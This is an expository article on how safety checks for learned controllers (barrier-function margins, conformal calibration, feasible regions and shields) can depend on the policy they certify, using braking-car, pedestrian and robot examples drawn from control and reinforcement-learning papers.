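# When a controller's safety check depends on the controller: circularity and iterative verification

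## What is a policy-dependent safety term?

A policy-dependent safety term is a quantity in a controller's safety condition whose value or validity changes when the controller changes. Such terms arise when engineers use machine learning to build controllers for cars, drones and robots. Engineers' assurance against crashes often rests on quantities calculated from the controller itself, such as how large its errors get while it runs or how much distance it needs to stop. Training the controller further to improve its performance can make these quantities wrong. The subject belongs to control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, and to reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by rewarding desirable actions.

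### A car and a wall

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a car that must stop before a wall. The *state* of the system is the information needed now to predict what comes next, which here is the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The action is the acceleration a, which ranges from −10 m/s² (full braking) to 0 (coasting). The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, after which the new distance is d − 0.1v and the new speed is v + 0.1a. The *safety constraint* is that d ≥ 0 at every step. The reward is higher the less the car brakes, so it conflicts with safety.

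A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, and "controller" means the same thing. In practice the policy is often a neural network. For the car, some much simpler ones will do:

- full braking: a = −10 for as long as the car moves;
- gentle braking: a = −5 for as long as the car moves;
- late braking: coast until the last moment at which full braking still stops the car in time, then brake fully.

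All of these are closed-loop policies. A closed-loop controller computes its actions from information that arrives while the system runs, whereas an open-loop controller works out the whole sequence beforehand (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*). Plugging the policy into the dynamics gives a system that is also called "the closed loop", which *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) writes as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)k(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x and k is the policy. The action is no longer a free choice, so the starting state alone determines everything that follows. A *rollout* is one recorded run of the closed loop.

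A quick way to tell whether a safety term is policy-dependent is to check whether computing it requires the closed loop. The position of the wall and the strength of the brakes don't require it, and neither does the set of states from which at least *some* policy could stop the car. The quantities below are policy-dependent because they can't be computed without the closed loop.

### Checking every state, or a sample of runs

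*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification, here that the closed loop always satisfies d ≥ 0. Lindemann and colleagues separate exhaustive methods, such as model checking and theorem proving, from statistical methods, which cover only a chosen fraction of the system's behaviours.

An exhaustive result for the car might be that, under full braking, it stops in time from *every* state with d ≥ v²/20. A statistical result might be that, if the starting distance is drawn between 50 and 60 metres and the starting speed between 15 and 20 m/s, the car stays clear of the wall for five seconds under the policy with probability at least 90%. The statistical result is a good deal weaker because it covers no start outside those ranges and nothing after the fifth second, and it allows up to a 10% chance of a crash. But one can get it by running the car, without reasoning about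 the inside of a neural network.

In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) take a statistical approach because a bound that holds from all starting states is hard to get. They draw the starting states from a probability distribution. Their dynamics are deterministic, so the only randomness is in the choice of starting state, and "with probability 90%" refers to that choice.

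### The feasible region of a policy

A car doing 20 m/s at five metres from the wall satisfies the constraint d ≥ 0 but cannot avoid crashing. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define safety over the whole future. A policy is feasible in a state if following it from there never breaks the constraint, and the policy's *feasible region* is the set of all such states.

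Stopping the car from speed v at a constant deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres, so the feasible region is d ≥ v²/20 under full braking and d ≥ v²/10 under gentle braking. (The formula treats time as continuous. With steps of 0.1 seconds, full braking from 20 m/s takes 21 metres rather than 20.) If the car is 30 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s, full braking stops it with about ten metres to spare, but under gentle braking it hits the wall after two seconds at 10 m/s. Whether this state is safe therefore depends on the policy.

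Full braking happens to have the largest feasible region that any policy can have, which Yang and colleagues call the maximum feasible region. Every policy's own region lies inside it. (Late braking has the same region as full braking, at least in continuous time, although the driving looks nothing alike.)

How does one find the region when the policy is a neural network? With only two state variables one can brute-force it: in the braking tutorial, Yang and colleagues ran an episode from every state on the map and recorded which ones ended badly. With more variables that quickly becomes hopeless, and researchers compute a *safety value* instead, a function that assigns each state a number from which one can read off whether the state belongs to the region. A natural choice for the car is the smallest distance to the wall that it will ever reach. Under full braking this is d − v²/20, which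 comes to +10 in the example; under gentle braking it is d − v²/10, which comes to −10. (The tutorial has the opposite sign, with safe states at or below zero.)

Another safety value, from the 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues, is a discount factor slightly below 1 raised to the number of steps before the first violation. With a factor of 0.99, gentle braking in the example gets 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 because the crash comes at step 20. A state that never leads to a crash gets 0. Such functions satisfy a self-consistency equation that links a state's value to the next state's value *under the same policy*, so each function is specific to the policy it was computed for. The region also changes during training. In the tutorial's plots, the region of a learned braking policy is small after 10 iterations and close to the maximum after 10,000.

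### A certificate checked for a policy

A *certificate* is a function whose inequalities prove safety or stability without simulation. For safety, the usual certificate is a barrier function; *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses the two names interchangeably. The idea goes back to Nagumo in the 1940s, according to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). For a function h of the state, the safe set is the set where h ≥ 0. Nagumo gave conditions on how h changes at the edge of this set, where h = 0, that ensure a system starting inside never leaves. Control theorists call such a set forward invariant.

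Real systems add a complication, since nobody knows the dynamics exactly. Write f̂ for the model and ε for its error, so that the true dynamics are f̂ + ε, and let r, the *margin*, be the size of error that the policy is designed to tolerate. The robust barrier condition that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use is

⟨∇h, f̂⟩ + γh ≥ ‖∇h‖r.

The first term is the rate at which h changes according to the model. The second, with a constant γ > 0, allows h to fall quickly deep inside the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. The right-hand side is the fastest extra fall in h that a model error of size r could cause, since ‖∇h‖ measures how steeply h varies with the state. The first two terms together must offset this extra fall.

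If the true error stays within r, the true rate of change of h is at least −γh. Then h at time t is at least e^(−γt) times its starting value, so h never goes negative if it starts at or above zero. The theorem also assumes a continuous policy and a closed, bounded safe set. The Lyapunov counterpart proves stability rather than safety. It uses a function V that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, and requires ⟨∇V, f̂⟩ + cV ≤ −‖∇V‖r with c > 0, which makes V shrink exponentially.

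Suppose h = d − v²/10 and γ = 1, and the car is 45 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, so h = 5. In continuous time, the barrier condition becomes a ≤ −3.75 − 1.03r. The car must then brake at 3.75 m/s² or harder if r = 0, at about 4.8 or harder if r = 1, and at about 5.8 or harder if r = 2. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues turn this condition into a policy by having an optimiser pick, at each state, the permitted action closest to some preferred one. If the preferred action is coasting, the car brakes at exactly those minimum values, so choosing the margin r amounts to choosing the policy.

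h qualifies as a robust barrier function if, at each state, some permitted action satisfies the condition. Whether such an action exists depends on the model, the brakes and r, but not on any particular policy. The safety theorem also requires that the action the policy picks satisfy the condition at every state in question. A verifier therefore has to insert the policy's own actions into the condition, which makes the result of the check policy-dependent even when h is unchanged.

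Gentle braking passes this check for h = d − v²/10 with r = 0, but late braking fails it. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, the car is on the edge of the safe set (h = 0) and still coasting, so h is falling at 20 metres per second. Late braking is still safe from there, because the car coasts for one more second, brakes fully, and stops just at the wall. A failed check means that this proof does not work for this policy, not that the policy crashes.

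### A margin measured from rollouts

Classical robust control takes r from a known bound on the model error over all states and actions, but for a learned model that bound is usually unknown. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, proposed measuring the error instead and using the result in barrier and Lyapunov certificates, an approach they named conformal robustness. The *score* of a rollout is the largest model error that occurs during it. A score of at most r is enough for the safety of that run, since errors at states the car never visited don't affect it.

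Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that turns a set of scores into a margin. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it assumes nothing about the model and very little about the data. The "split" version fits the model on one set of data and calibrates the margin on another, which takes little more than sorting the scores.

Suppose nine calibration runs of the car give scores of 0.7, 0.3, 1.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 1.6, 0.6 and 0.8 m/s² of unpredicted acceleration. The margin should have *coverage* of 1 − α = 80%, meaning that a new run's score falls within it with probability at least 0.8.

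1. Sort the scores: 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6.
2. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of runs and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8.
3. Take the kth smallest score as the *threshold* q. Here q = 1.1.

This works because a tenth run's score is equally likely to land in any of the ten places when sorted with the nine old scores from lowest to highest, provided all ten runs come from the same distribution. The new score is at most 1.1 exactly when it lands in one of the first eight places, which has an 8 in 10 chance.

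Asking for 95% from the same nine runs gives k = 10, and there is no tenth score to take, so the threshold is infinite and useless. Lindemann and colleagues give the minimum as (1 − α)/α runs, which is 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. They also stress that the guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over new runs. For one particular set of nine, the true coverage scatters around 80% with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points; with 999 runs the figure is just over one point. (A slightly stricter quantile gives a guarantee, at a chosen confidence, for the calibration set in hand.)

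The argument assumes that the calibration runs and the new run come from the same distribution. Strictly, they only need to be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling their order leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. Changing the policy can break this assumption, because the policy determines which states the car passes through and how hard it brakes there, and the model error can depend on both. If the model is accurate for gentle braking and poor for hard braking, the nine scores above, collected under gentle braking, give no guarantee for a car that brakes hard.

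Some measured margins do not depend on the policy. Lindemann and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach two locations known only through noisy sensors, and they use the sensor error as the score. Over 500 repetitions, they measured coverage of 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% with calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 samples, respectively, against a target of 95%. The sensor noise is the same wherever the robot drives, so the margin stays valid whatever route it takes. They also mention a variant in which the error grows with the robot's distance from the location. If the robot takes its readings on the way, the route affects the scores, and the margin becomes policy-dependent.

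A safety term can also depend on the policy through other people's reactions. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a self-driving car that keeps clear of a pedestrian. The score for each run is the largest distance, at any moment, between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions, and a high quantile of these scores becomes the safety radius around the predicted path. But pedestrians cross differently in front of a slow car than in front of one that speeds up, so runs with the slow car are not exchangeable with runs in which the car accelerates.

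The margin, the feasible region and the certificate thus get their dependence on the policy in different places:

| Safety term | What one computes | From which policy | What a policy update can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin measured from rollouts | A high quantile of the scores, one score per rollout | The policy in use during the calibration runs | The distribution of the scores, so that the old threshold covers too few of the new runs, or is larger than necessary |
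| Feasible region, or safety value | The states from which the policy never breaks the constraint, or a number for each state that identifies them | The policy that the system follows from each state onwards | Which states belong to the region: some may enter and others may drop out |
| Certificate checked for a policy | Whether the inequality holds at every state in question | The policy whose actions the verifier inserts into the inequality | Whether the inequality still holds, even if the function h stays the same |

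## Why can a policy update undo its own safety check?

A margin measured from rollouts holds for the policy that produced those rollouts. That would be no problem if engineers only wanted to know how large an existing policy's errors get. But they measure the margin in order to build a new policy with it, and the new policy produces rollouts of its own. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe this in their 2026 paper as a circular dependence:

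- The margin r determines the policy. Write π_r for the policy that results from putting r into the robust barrier condition. For the car, a larger r meant harder braking.
- The policy π_r determines the rollouts.
- The rollouts determine the scores, and therefore how large the margin needs to be.

Write Q(π) for the (1 − α) quantile of the scores under a policy π, which is the smallest number that at least a share 1 − α of all possible runs stay within. (The threshold q from a calibration set is an estimate of Q(π) from a limited number of runs.) A margin is *self-consistent* if

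r = Q(π_r),

so that building the policy with r and then measuring its errors gives r back. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the car's model gets worse as the car brakes harder, so that Q(π_r) = 0.6 + 0.5r, in m/s². An engineer who calibrates with r = 0 measures 0.6 and builds π_0.6. Under that policy the quantile is 0.9, so a margin of 0.6 covers too few runs. Raising the margin to 0.9 produces a policy that needs 1.05. The self-consistent margin is 1.2, which in this example is also the smallest margin large enough for its own policy, since r ≥ 0.6 + 0.5r only when r ≥ 1.2. If the model instead got better with harder braking, the old margin would be larger than necessary, which would reduce performance but not safety.

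"Measure r, then build π_r" breaks the conformal argument's requirement that old and new runs come from the same distribution. The new run comes from a different policy, which the engineer computed from the old runs' scores. Collecting more calibration data under the old policy doesn't help, because it only improves the estimate of that policy's quantile, not the new policy's.

An engineer could instead fix the policy first and calibrate afterwards, by guessing a margin r, building π_r, running it and measuring the threshold. If the threshold is at most r, the check is sound (at a chosen confidence), because the policy did not change between the measurement and its use. If the threshold is above r, the engineer needs a larger margin, which means building a new policy and measuring again. Each measurement also requires running a policy that nobody has checked yet.

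### A margin that causes the crash

A stale margin can have severe effects. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues constructed an example in which it turns a safe system into one that fails in every run.

The state is a single number x and the safe set is x ≥ 0. The learned model is ẋ = u, so in the model a positive action moves the state up, away from the edge of the safe set. The true dynamics are ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so a positive action actually moves the state down, toward the edge. The model error is the true dynamics minus the model, which is −(2 + x)u.

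Each run starts at a point drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and lasts T = 2 seconds. The target coverage is 90%, and the calibration policy always applies u = −0.3. The margin then follows in three steps:

1. The true dynamics become ẋ = 0.3(1 + x), with the solution x(t) = (1 + x(0))e^(0.3t) − 1. The state only ever rises, so every calibration run is safe.
2. The size of the error is 0.3(2 + x), which is largest at the end of the run. The score is therefore 0.3(1 + (1 + x(0))e^0.6), which ranges from 0.85 for a start at 0 to 1.39 for a start at 1.
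3. The score increases with the starting point, so its 90% quantile is the score of a run that starts at 0.9. This gives r = 0.3(1 + 1.9e^0.6) ≈ 1.34.

This is the exact quantile, so what follows has nothing to do with bad luck in the calibration sample.

Now the engineer builds a *safety filter*, a policy that changes a preferred action only as much as the barrier condition requires. The preferred action is still −0.3. With h = x and γ = 0.5, the condition is u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34, so the filter applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x between x = 0 and x = 1. This action is positive, so the true state falls. A run that starts at x = 1, as far from the edge as possible, leaves the safe set after about 0.63 seconds, and all the others leave sooner. The scores now lie between 2.68 and 2.73, about twice the margin, so coverage is 0% instead of 90%.

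The calibration runs contained a large error. The model predicted that x would fall at a rate of 0.3, but it actually rose at that rate or faster. This error pointed away from the edge, and the score records only an error's size. The barrier condition therefore treats an error of size 1.34 as a possible push *towards* the edge and compensates with a positive action, which pushes the state over the edge.

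A bigger margin does not help, because the error is proportional to the action. At the edge, the filter applies u = r to offset an error of size r, and that action creates an error of size 2r. Recalibrating under the new filter gives a margin of 2.73, and doing so once more gives about 6.6. With these numbers, no margin is large enough for the policy it produces, so none is self-consistent. The filter with no margin would have been safe, because it applies a negative action at every x > 0, so the state rises.

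The example is extreme, and anyone who plotted the calibration runs would notice the state moving the wrong way. (The safe set is also unbounded, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but this doesn't cause the failure, because the runs leave through the edge at 0.) A smaller model error can be harmless. If the true response were ẋ = 0.5u, with the right sign but half the strength, the same calibration would give a margin of 0.15, and the errors under the filter would stay within it. So the circularity doesn't invalidate every measured margin, but the calibration scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

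### When the surroundings react

In that example, the safety check depends on the controller through the system's own dynamics. It can also depend on the controller through the surroundings, such as a nearby pedestrian. The car's plan depends on the safety radius, and the radius depends on how the pedestrian responds to the plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in their 2025 paper.

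For example, the paper's simulated pedestrian walks in a straight line at a speed of 0.5, in the units of the simulation, when there is no car. A nearby car adds a movement directly away from the car at a speed of 1/(s² + 1), where s is the distance between them. This added speed is 0.1 at a distance of 3, but 0.5 at a distance of 1, as fast as the pedestrian walks. By design, the predictor ignores this reaction and always predicts the straight line.

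Suppose the car starts with a large radius and keeps well away from the pedestrian. The pedestrian hardly deviates, so the scores are small and calibration yields a small radius. The new plan uses that radius to pass much closer, the pedestrian swerves, and the radius no longer covers the deviation. Here a larger radius leads to smaller errors, the reverse of the wrong-sign example, yet the calibrated radius still fails. An especially cautious calibration policy doesn't prevent this, because the data it produces make a much closer pass look acceptable.

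The car in this simulation plans its whole sequence of actions in advance, without reacting to the pedestrian. The pedestrian's reactions alone create the dependence.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this effect *endogenous distribution shift* because the controller itself causes the change, rather than something external such as the weather. The paper's controller uses model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. Calibration runs use a version with no safety allowance for prediction errors. Conformal prediction then supplies the allowance, and the resulting controller would be safe if the other agents behaved as they did during calibration. But those agents respond to the new controller, and nobody knows in advance how their behaviour will change.

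### What the fixed-policy guarantee does prove

The paper by Hsu and Tsukamoto that introduced conformal robustness proves a safety theorem for controllers that use a learned model. Suppose conformal prediction gives a margin r with failure probability α, and a function h has, at every state, some permitted action that satisfies the robust barrier condition. Then any policy that always picks such an action, and doesn't change abruptly between neighbouring states, keeps the system in the safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. A companion theorem gives exponential stability with the same probability.

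The proof has two parts. First, with probability at least 1 − α, the model error stays within r for the whole run. Second, whenever the error stays within r, the barrier condition keeps the state safe. The second part uses only calculus and holds for any policy that satisfies the condition, regardless of which data the margin came from.

The first part rests on Hsu and Tsukamoto's explicit assumption that the new run's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores. They don't require the same control inputs in every run, and scores can be exchangeable even when the inputs differ. If every run, including the new one, drew its controller at random from the same pool, shuffling the runs would not change the joint distribution of their scores. But a controller synthesised from the margin depends on the calibration scores, so the new run's controller is chosen differently from the others.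 The assumption can still hold if the error is the same whatever the controller does. In general it fails, and the theorem then doesn't apply to the controller it was supposed to cover.

The method worked in simulations of four systems. One was a cruise controller set to drive at 20 m/s behind a car doing 15 m/s while keeping a gap of at least one second's travel. Calibration gave a margin of 0.102. The filter with this margin kept the gap for five seconds in 30 runs from different starting states, and the filter without a margin did not. The tests with a pendulum, a steered car and a pole on a cart had the same result.

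A likely reason the circularity caused no trouble for the cruise controller is the kind of model error. The learned model could represent every term of the true dynamics except a drag force that grows with the square of the speed. That error depends on the car's speed and hardly at all on the force the controller applies, so a new filter changes the error only by changing the speed. In the wrong-sign example, however, the error is proportional to the action. The simulations are good evidence that a margin helps against model error, but weaker evidence that a margin still works after the policy changes, because a test system whose errors barely depend on the policy cannot reveal the problem.

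Hsu and Tsukamoto also treat certificates that satisfy the barrier condition only approximately. They collect a second calibration set under the new controller and measure the size of the violations. These violation scores come from the right policy, but the margin for model error still comes from the first set, and the result still assumes that the first set's scores are exchangeable with the new run's.

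Hsu and Tsukamoto suggest keeping the old calibration runs and correcting for the change with weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to runs that resemble the new one. The guaranteed coverage then drops by a weighted sum of distances, each measuring how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when an old score and the new one are swapped. Each distance ranges from 0, when nothing changes, to 1, when the two distributions don't overlap. In the wrong-sign example, the old scores end at 1.39 and the new ones begin at 2.68, so every distance is 1, and any weights that give a finite threshold reduce the guarantee to zero. Weighting can only work if the old policy sometimes produced runs like those of the new one.

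Even when the two distributions overlap somewhat, one needs to know how they relate. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such methods rely on quantities like the ratio of the two probability densities, which are hard to evaluate, particularly in high-dimensional spaces, and that this has limited their use in practice. It instead makes the ratio a setting that the designer adjusts, starting from a policy already known to be safe.

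### Self-consistent, safe and settled

Discussions of this circularity easily confuse three properties: that the margin is self-consistent, that the currently deployed policy is safe, and that the updates converge. The invented braking example, with Q(π_r) = 0.6 + 0.5r, is enough to show that they are different.

A policy can have the promised coverage without a self-consistent margin. At r = 2 the quantile is 1.6, so the margin covers more runs than it has to. The car brakes harder than necessary, but the safety argument still holds because it requires only r ≥ Q(π_r). Coverage isn't necessary for safety either, since the calibration policy in the wrong-sign example was safe in every run without any margin.

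A self-consistent margin is useful only if the policy can satisfy the barrier condition with it. For the car at 45 metres and 20 m/s, with h = d − v²/10 as before, a margin of 7 would require braking at about 11 m/s². The brakes can only reach 10, so that margin would not work there even if it were the self-consistent one.

Whether the margins converge is a separate question from whether each one is large enough. Suppose the engineer replaces r with the newly measured quantile in every episode. Starting from 0, the margins are 0.6, 0.9, 1.05, 1.125 and so on. They converge to 1.2, but each is too small for the policy that uses it. Starting from 3, the margins are 2.1, 1.65, 1.425 and so on. They also converge to 1.2, but each is large enough. A procedure that alternated forever between 1.5 and 2 would never converge, yet it would have valid coverage in every episode.

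Published methods differ in which property they aim for. *Who Moved My Distribution?* looks for an allowance whose distribution no longer shifts, and states its safety requirement for the controller at that point. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2025) object that the safety guarantee of an earlier method for robots in crowds, by Huang and colleagues, begins only after convergence, which may never happen. If the updates happen on real streets, pedestrians encounter the controller before that guarantee applies.

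Both papers by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore list safety in every episode and convergence as separate goals. To keep each episode safe, they add a transfer allowance to the measured threshold before the next policy runs. The 2025 paper also assumes that the initial radius is already safe, for example two metres around the predicted path, whereas the 2026 paper allows an unsafe initial policy and starts its guarantee with the first update. Convergence requires a further condition on how strongly the scores respond to the margin. A margin that has stopped moving shows neither safety nor convergence, since a procedure that changed r by only 0.1% per episode would look settled at any value, including one that is much too small.

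## Can the circle be avoided by fixing the safety term?

The circularity disappears if the safety term does not depend on the learned policy. Engineers can arrange this by choosing a margin large enough for every policy, or by checking a fixed backup policy instead of the learned one. Either way, they prove safety once and can then train without repeating the proof, but the learned policy is allowed fewer actions.

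### A margin large enough for every policy

A *worst-case margin* is an upper bound on the size of the model error at every permitted state and action. A policy only determines which states and actions occur, so no policy can produce a score above this bound while the system stays within the permitted states. Using the bound as r in the barrier condition keeps the system within those states. The engineer needs no calibration runs, and the guarantee covers every run rather than a share 1 − α of them.

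Knowing the bound is the hard part, because measurements alone can't supply it. The error at an untested state could be anything unless one also knows how quickly the error can change from one state to the next, so the bound has to rest on prior knowledge, such as the lowest friction a road can have. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) ran into this difficulty in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One of the safe-learning methods they compared, REVEL, requires an explicit model of the environment's worst-case dynamics. They considered such a model hard to develop for their eight tasks with moving objects, so they ran REVEL only on the other five.

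A bound that covers every situation can also be so large that it rules out safe tasks. Suppose the car brakes at 10 m/s² on a dry road, as its model predicts, but loses 6 m/s² of that on ice. If the controller can't tell which road it is on, it can count on only 4 m/s², so it must allow 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 20 metres. It then has to reject any task that requires driving at 20 m/s towards the wall from 30 metres away, even on a dry road, where the car could stop in time.

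In the wrong-sign example, a worst-case margin rules out every policy. If actions range from −1 to 1 and states from 0 to 1, the error can be as large as 3. At the edge of the safe set, the barrier condition then requires u ≥ 3, which no permitted action satisfies. Getting no filter is better than getting one that fails in every run, but the margin is too pessimistic, because always applying −0.3 is safe.

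Errors also build up when a controller predicts many steps ahead. An unknown acceleration of up to 1 m/s² can shift the car's position by up to half a metre after one second and 12.5 metres after five. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019), this build-up can make verification fail even when the system is safe.

Robust planners compute a *tube*, a set around the planned path that should contain every path the real system could take. Feedback keeps the tube narrow, but the planner must reserve part of the control range for corrections, which leaves fewer actions for the plan itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses tubes computed from learned models rather than from a known bound, but its planner faces the same problem. The planner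 usually failed to find an acceptable plan in at most 2% of time steps, but it failed in about 39% in the worst case, a robot-arm task.

### A shield with a fixed backup policy

*Shielding* puts a check between the learned policy and the system. Bastani's version, *model predictive shielding*, assumes a model that predicts the next state exactly. It also requires a backup policy and an *invariant set*, a set of safe states that the system never leaves under the backup policy. For the car, the backup policy can be full braking, and the invariant set is all states where the car is stopped in front of the wall.

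A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy, starting from there, reaches the invariant set within N steps without breaking the safety constraint on the way. *Recoverable* has a simple meaning for a robot with brakes, as *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) explains: the robot can still brake safely to a stop. The shield goes through the same routine at every time step:

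1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The shield uses the model to predict the next state.
3. From that predicted state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps to find out whether the state is recoverable.
4. If it is, the system carries out the proposed action. If it isn't, the system carries out the backup policy's action for the current state.

Take a car that starts 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, with a learned policy that always coasts. At that speed, each coasting step covers 2 metres and full braking takes 21 metres. At 24 metres, the shield allows coasting because it leads to 22 metres, where full braking can still stop the car in time. At 22 metres, coasting would lead to 20 metres, which is one metre too few, so the shield brakes. It rejects coasting until the car has slowed to 10 m/s, when there is room for exactly one more coasting step. After that, it brakes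 until the car stops at the wall.

Bastani proves by induction that the system always stays in recoverable states, all of which are safe. The system starts in a recoverable state. Now suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield allows the proposed action, it has already checked that the next state is recoverable. If it overrides the action, the backup policy takes over. Because the current state is recoverable, this policy follows a safe path to the invariant set. After one step, the rest of the path still leads there safely, so the next state is also recoverable.

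The proof assumes nothing about how the learned policy chooses its proposals, so engineers can retrain the policy after every episode, or even replace it in the middle of a run, without a new proof. The set of recoverable states depends on the backup policy's closed loop, which stays the same when the learned policy changes.

Bastani tested this on a cart that must travel to the right while keeping a pole upright. The learned policy had trained on runs of 200 steps, and over that length it was safe even without a shield. Over 1,000 steps without a shield, almost none of the states it visited were safe. The same shield kept it safe throughout at both lengths.

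### What the backup policy costs

The shield lets the learned policy enter only states from which the backup policy can keep the car safe. With gentle braking as the backup, the coasting car needs 41 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so the shield intervenes at 42 metres instead of 22. Thirty metres from the wall, it permits a speed of about 17 m/s, whereas a shield with full braking permits about 24 m/s. Driving at 20 m/s there is safe because full braking can stop the car in time, but the weaker shield forbids it because gentle braking can't.

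Bastani's experiment included a very weak backup of this kind, which could balance the pole near upright but could not bring the system back from anywhere else. The shield therefore kept the system inside the invariant set. The cart never became unsafe, but it barely moved and earned the lowest reward of the three versions tested.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, report a more extreme case. For a simulated hopping robot, their shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the backup policy alone earned the maximum reward for staying upright.

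How much the safety check limits the robot also depends on what the backup does when it takes over. Braking to a halt is safe, but it doesn't get a robot around an obstacle. Banerjee and colleagues therefore kept the recoverability check and changed the override. When a proposed action fails the check, a planner searches five steps ahead for the highest-reward path that stays within recoverable states, and the ordinary backup takes over only if the planner finds none. The planner ranks paths partly by the learned policy's estimate of long-term reward. This doesn't bring back the circularity, because the estimate only affects which recoverable path the planner chooses, not which states count as recoverable.

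They compared this *dynamic* shielding with the original method on 13 simulated tasks, with five random seeds per task. On the eight tasks with moving objects, the results in their table average 21 shield interventions per episode for dynamic shielding and 90 for the original, a reduction of 76%. (Their text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1, which don't match the table, although the conclusion is the same.)

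Dynamic shielding also earned more reward on seven of those eight tasks and tied on the other. In one of them, where the robot must pass through gaps in two thick, rotating walls, dynamic shielding earned an average return of 13.0, against −0.9 for the original method. The original method's backup pushed the robot back outside whenever it tried to cross the first wall, and in most runs the robot still hadn't got past that wall by the end of training.

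Dynamic shielding did better because it gave the robot better actions near the limits, and the learned policy trained on those actions. It didn't count more states as safe, since both methods use the same test of recoverability. But the planner took an average of 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened, which would be too slow for a car that must act every 0.1 seconds, though the code was unoptimised. Both methods also had a perfect, deterministic model of the environment, so the experiment shows the drawbacks of shielding when the check itself is reliable.

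### When the circle returns

Shielding avoids the circle only if the backup policy and the model don't change along with the learned policy. Suppose the car is 25 metres from the wall at 20 m/s when engineers switch the backup from full braking to gentle braking. The state was recoverable under the old backup but isn't under the new one, so the induction fails. Changing the backup between runs is safe if the next run starts in a state that is recoverable under the new backup, because the shield always simulates the current one. A safety policy trained alongside the task policy needs a separate argument that each update preserves safety.

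Engineers have a reason to retrain the backup when the learned policy changes. Bastani suggests using reinforcement learning, on states that the learned policy reaches, to train the part of the backup that returns the system to the invariant set. A changed policy may reach states where the old backup performs poorly. The shield would still be safe there, but it would intervene more than necessary.

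A wrong model is more dangerous than a weak backup. In the wrong-sign example, the model predicts that a positive action moves the state away from the edge, so a backup that always applies +0.3 passes every simulated check. On the real system, it pushes the state over the edge. The check is wrong even though it doesn't depend on the learned policy. The natural remedy is to fit the model to data from the real system, but the learned policy influences which data the system produces.

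Goodall and Belardinelli's shield (AAMAS 2026) learns its model in this way, using Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. For every future step under the backup policy, the shield computes an ellipsoid of likely states. It allows the learned policy's action only if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set. Each step has its own permitted failure probability, and these add up over the run. At 0.0001 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 90%, provided the model's uncertainties are right.

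The pseudocode in Goodall and Belardinelli's appendix contains the circle in full. The shielded policy collects data, the data update the model, and the updated model is used both to train the next policy and to decide which actions the shield allows. Their safety theorem handles this by assumption:

- Someone supplies a linear backup policy and an invariant set that is valid for the real system, including its disturbances, whose bounds are known.
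- The dynamics don't change abruptly between neighbouring states.
- The model is *well calibrated*: with high probability, its prediction errors stay within a stated multiple of its own uncertainty.
- The distribution of future states is close enough to a normal distribution for the ellipsoids to be accurate.

The result cited to justify the calibration assumption bounds the error at every state and action at once, after any number of observations. Such a bound holds whatever data a changing policy collects, so it would break the circle. But it requires a known limit on how irregular the dynamics can be, which is much the same kind of knowledge as a worst-case margin. The result also takes the model's smoothness settings as given, whereas the implementation re-estimates them from the data, so the result doesn't establish that the fitted model is calibrated.

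In the experiments, the shield let through some safety violations early in training, which the authors attribute to imperfect calibration. By the end of training, it let through none in any of ten simulated environments, with five runs in each. These results support the claim that the shield works once the model is good, but not that every policy during training is safe. Recalibrating the model after each update would still leave each new policy unchecked when it first runs.

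Gronauer and colleagues let even more of the safety check change. In every round of training, they refit a group of neural-network models and re-estimate the *terminal set*, the set of states in which every plan has to end. They compute this set by drawing a convex boundary around all the states from which the planner has found an acceptable plan so far. The boundary also encloses states between these, which the planner may never have checked. Their safety argument assumes that the models capture the real system's behaviour, which they call a very strong assumption.

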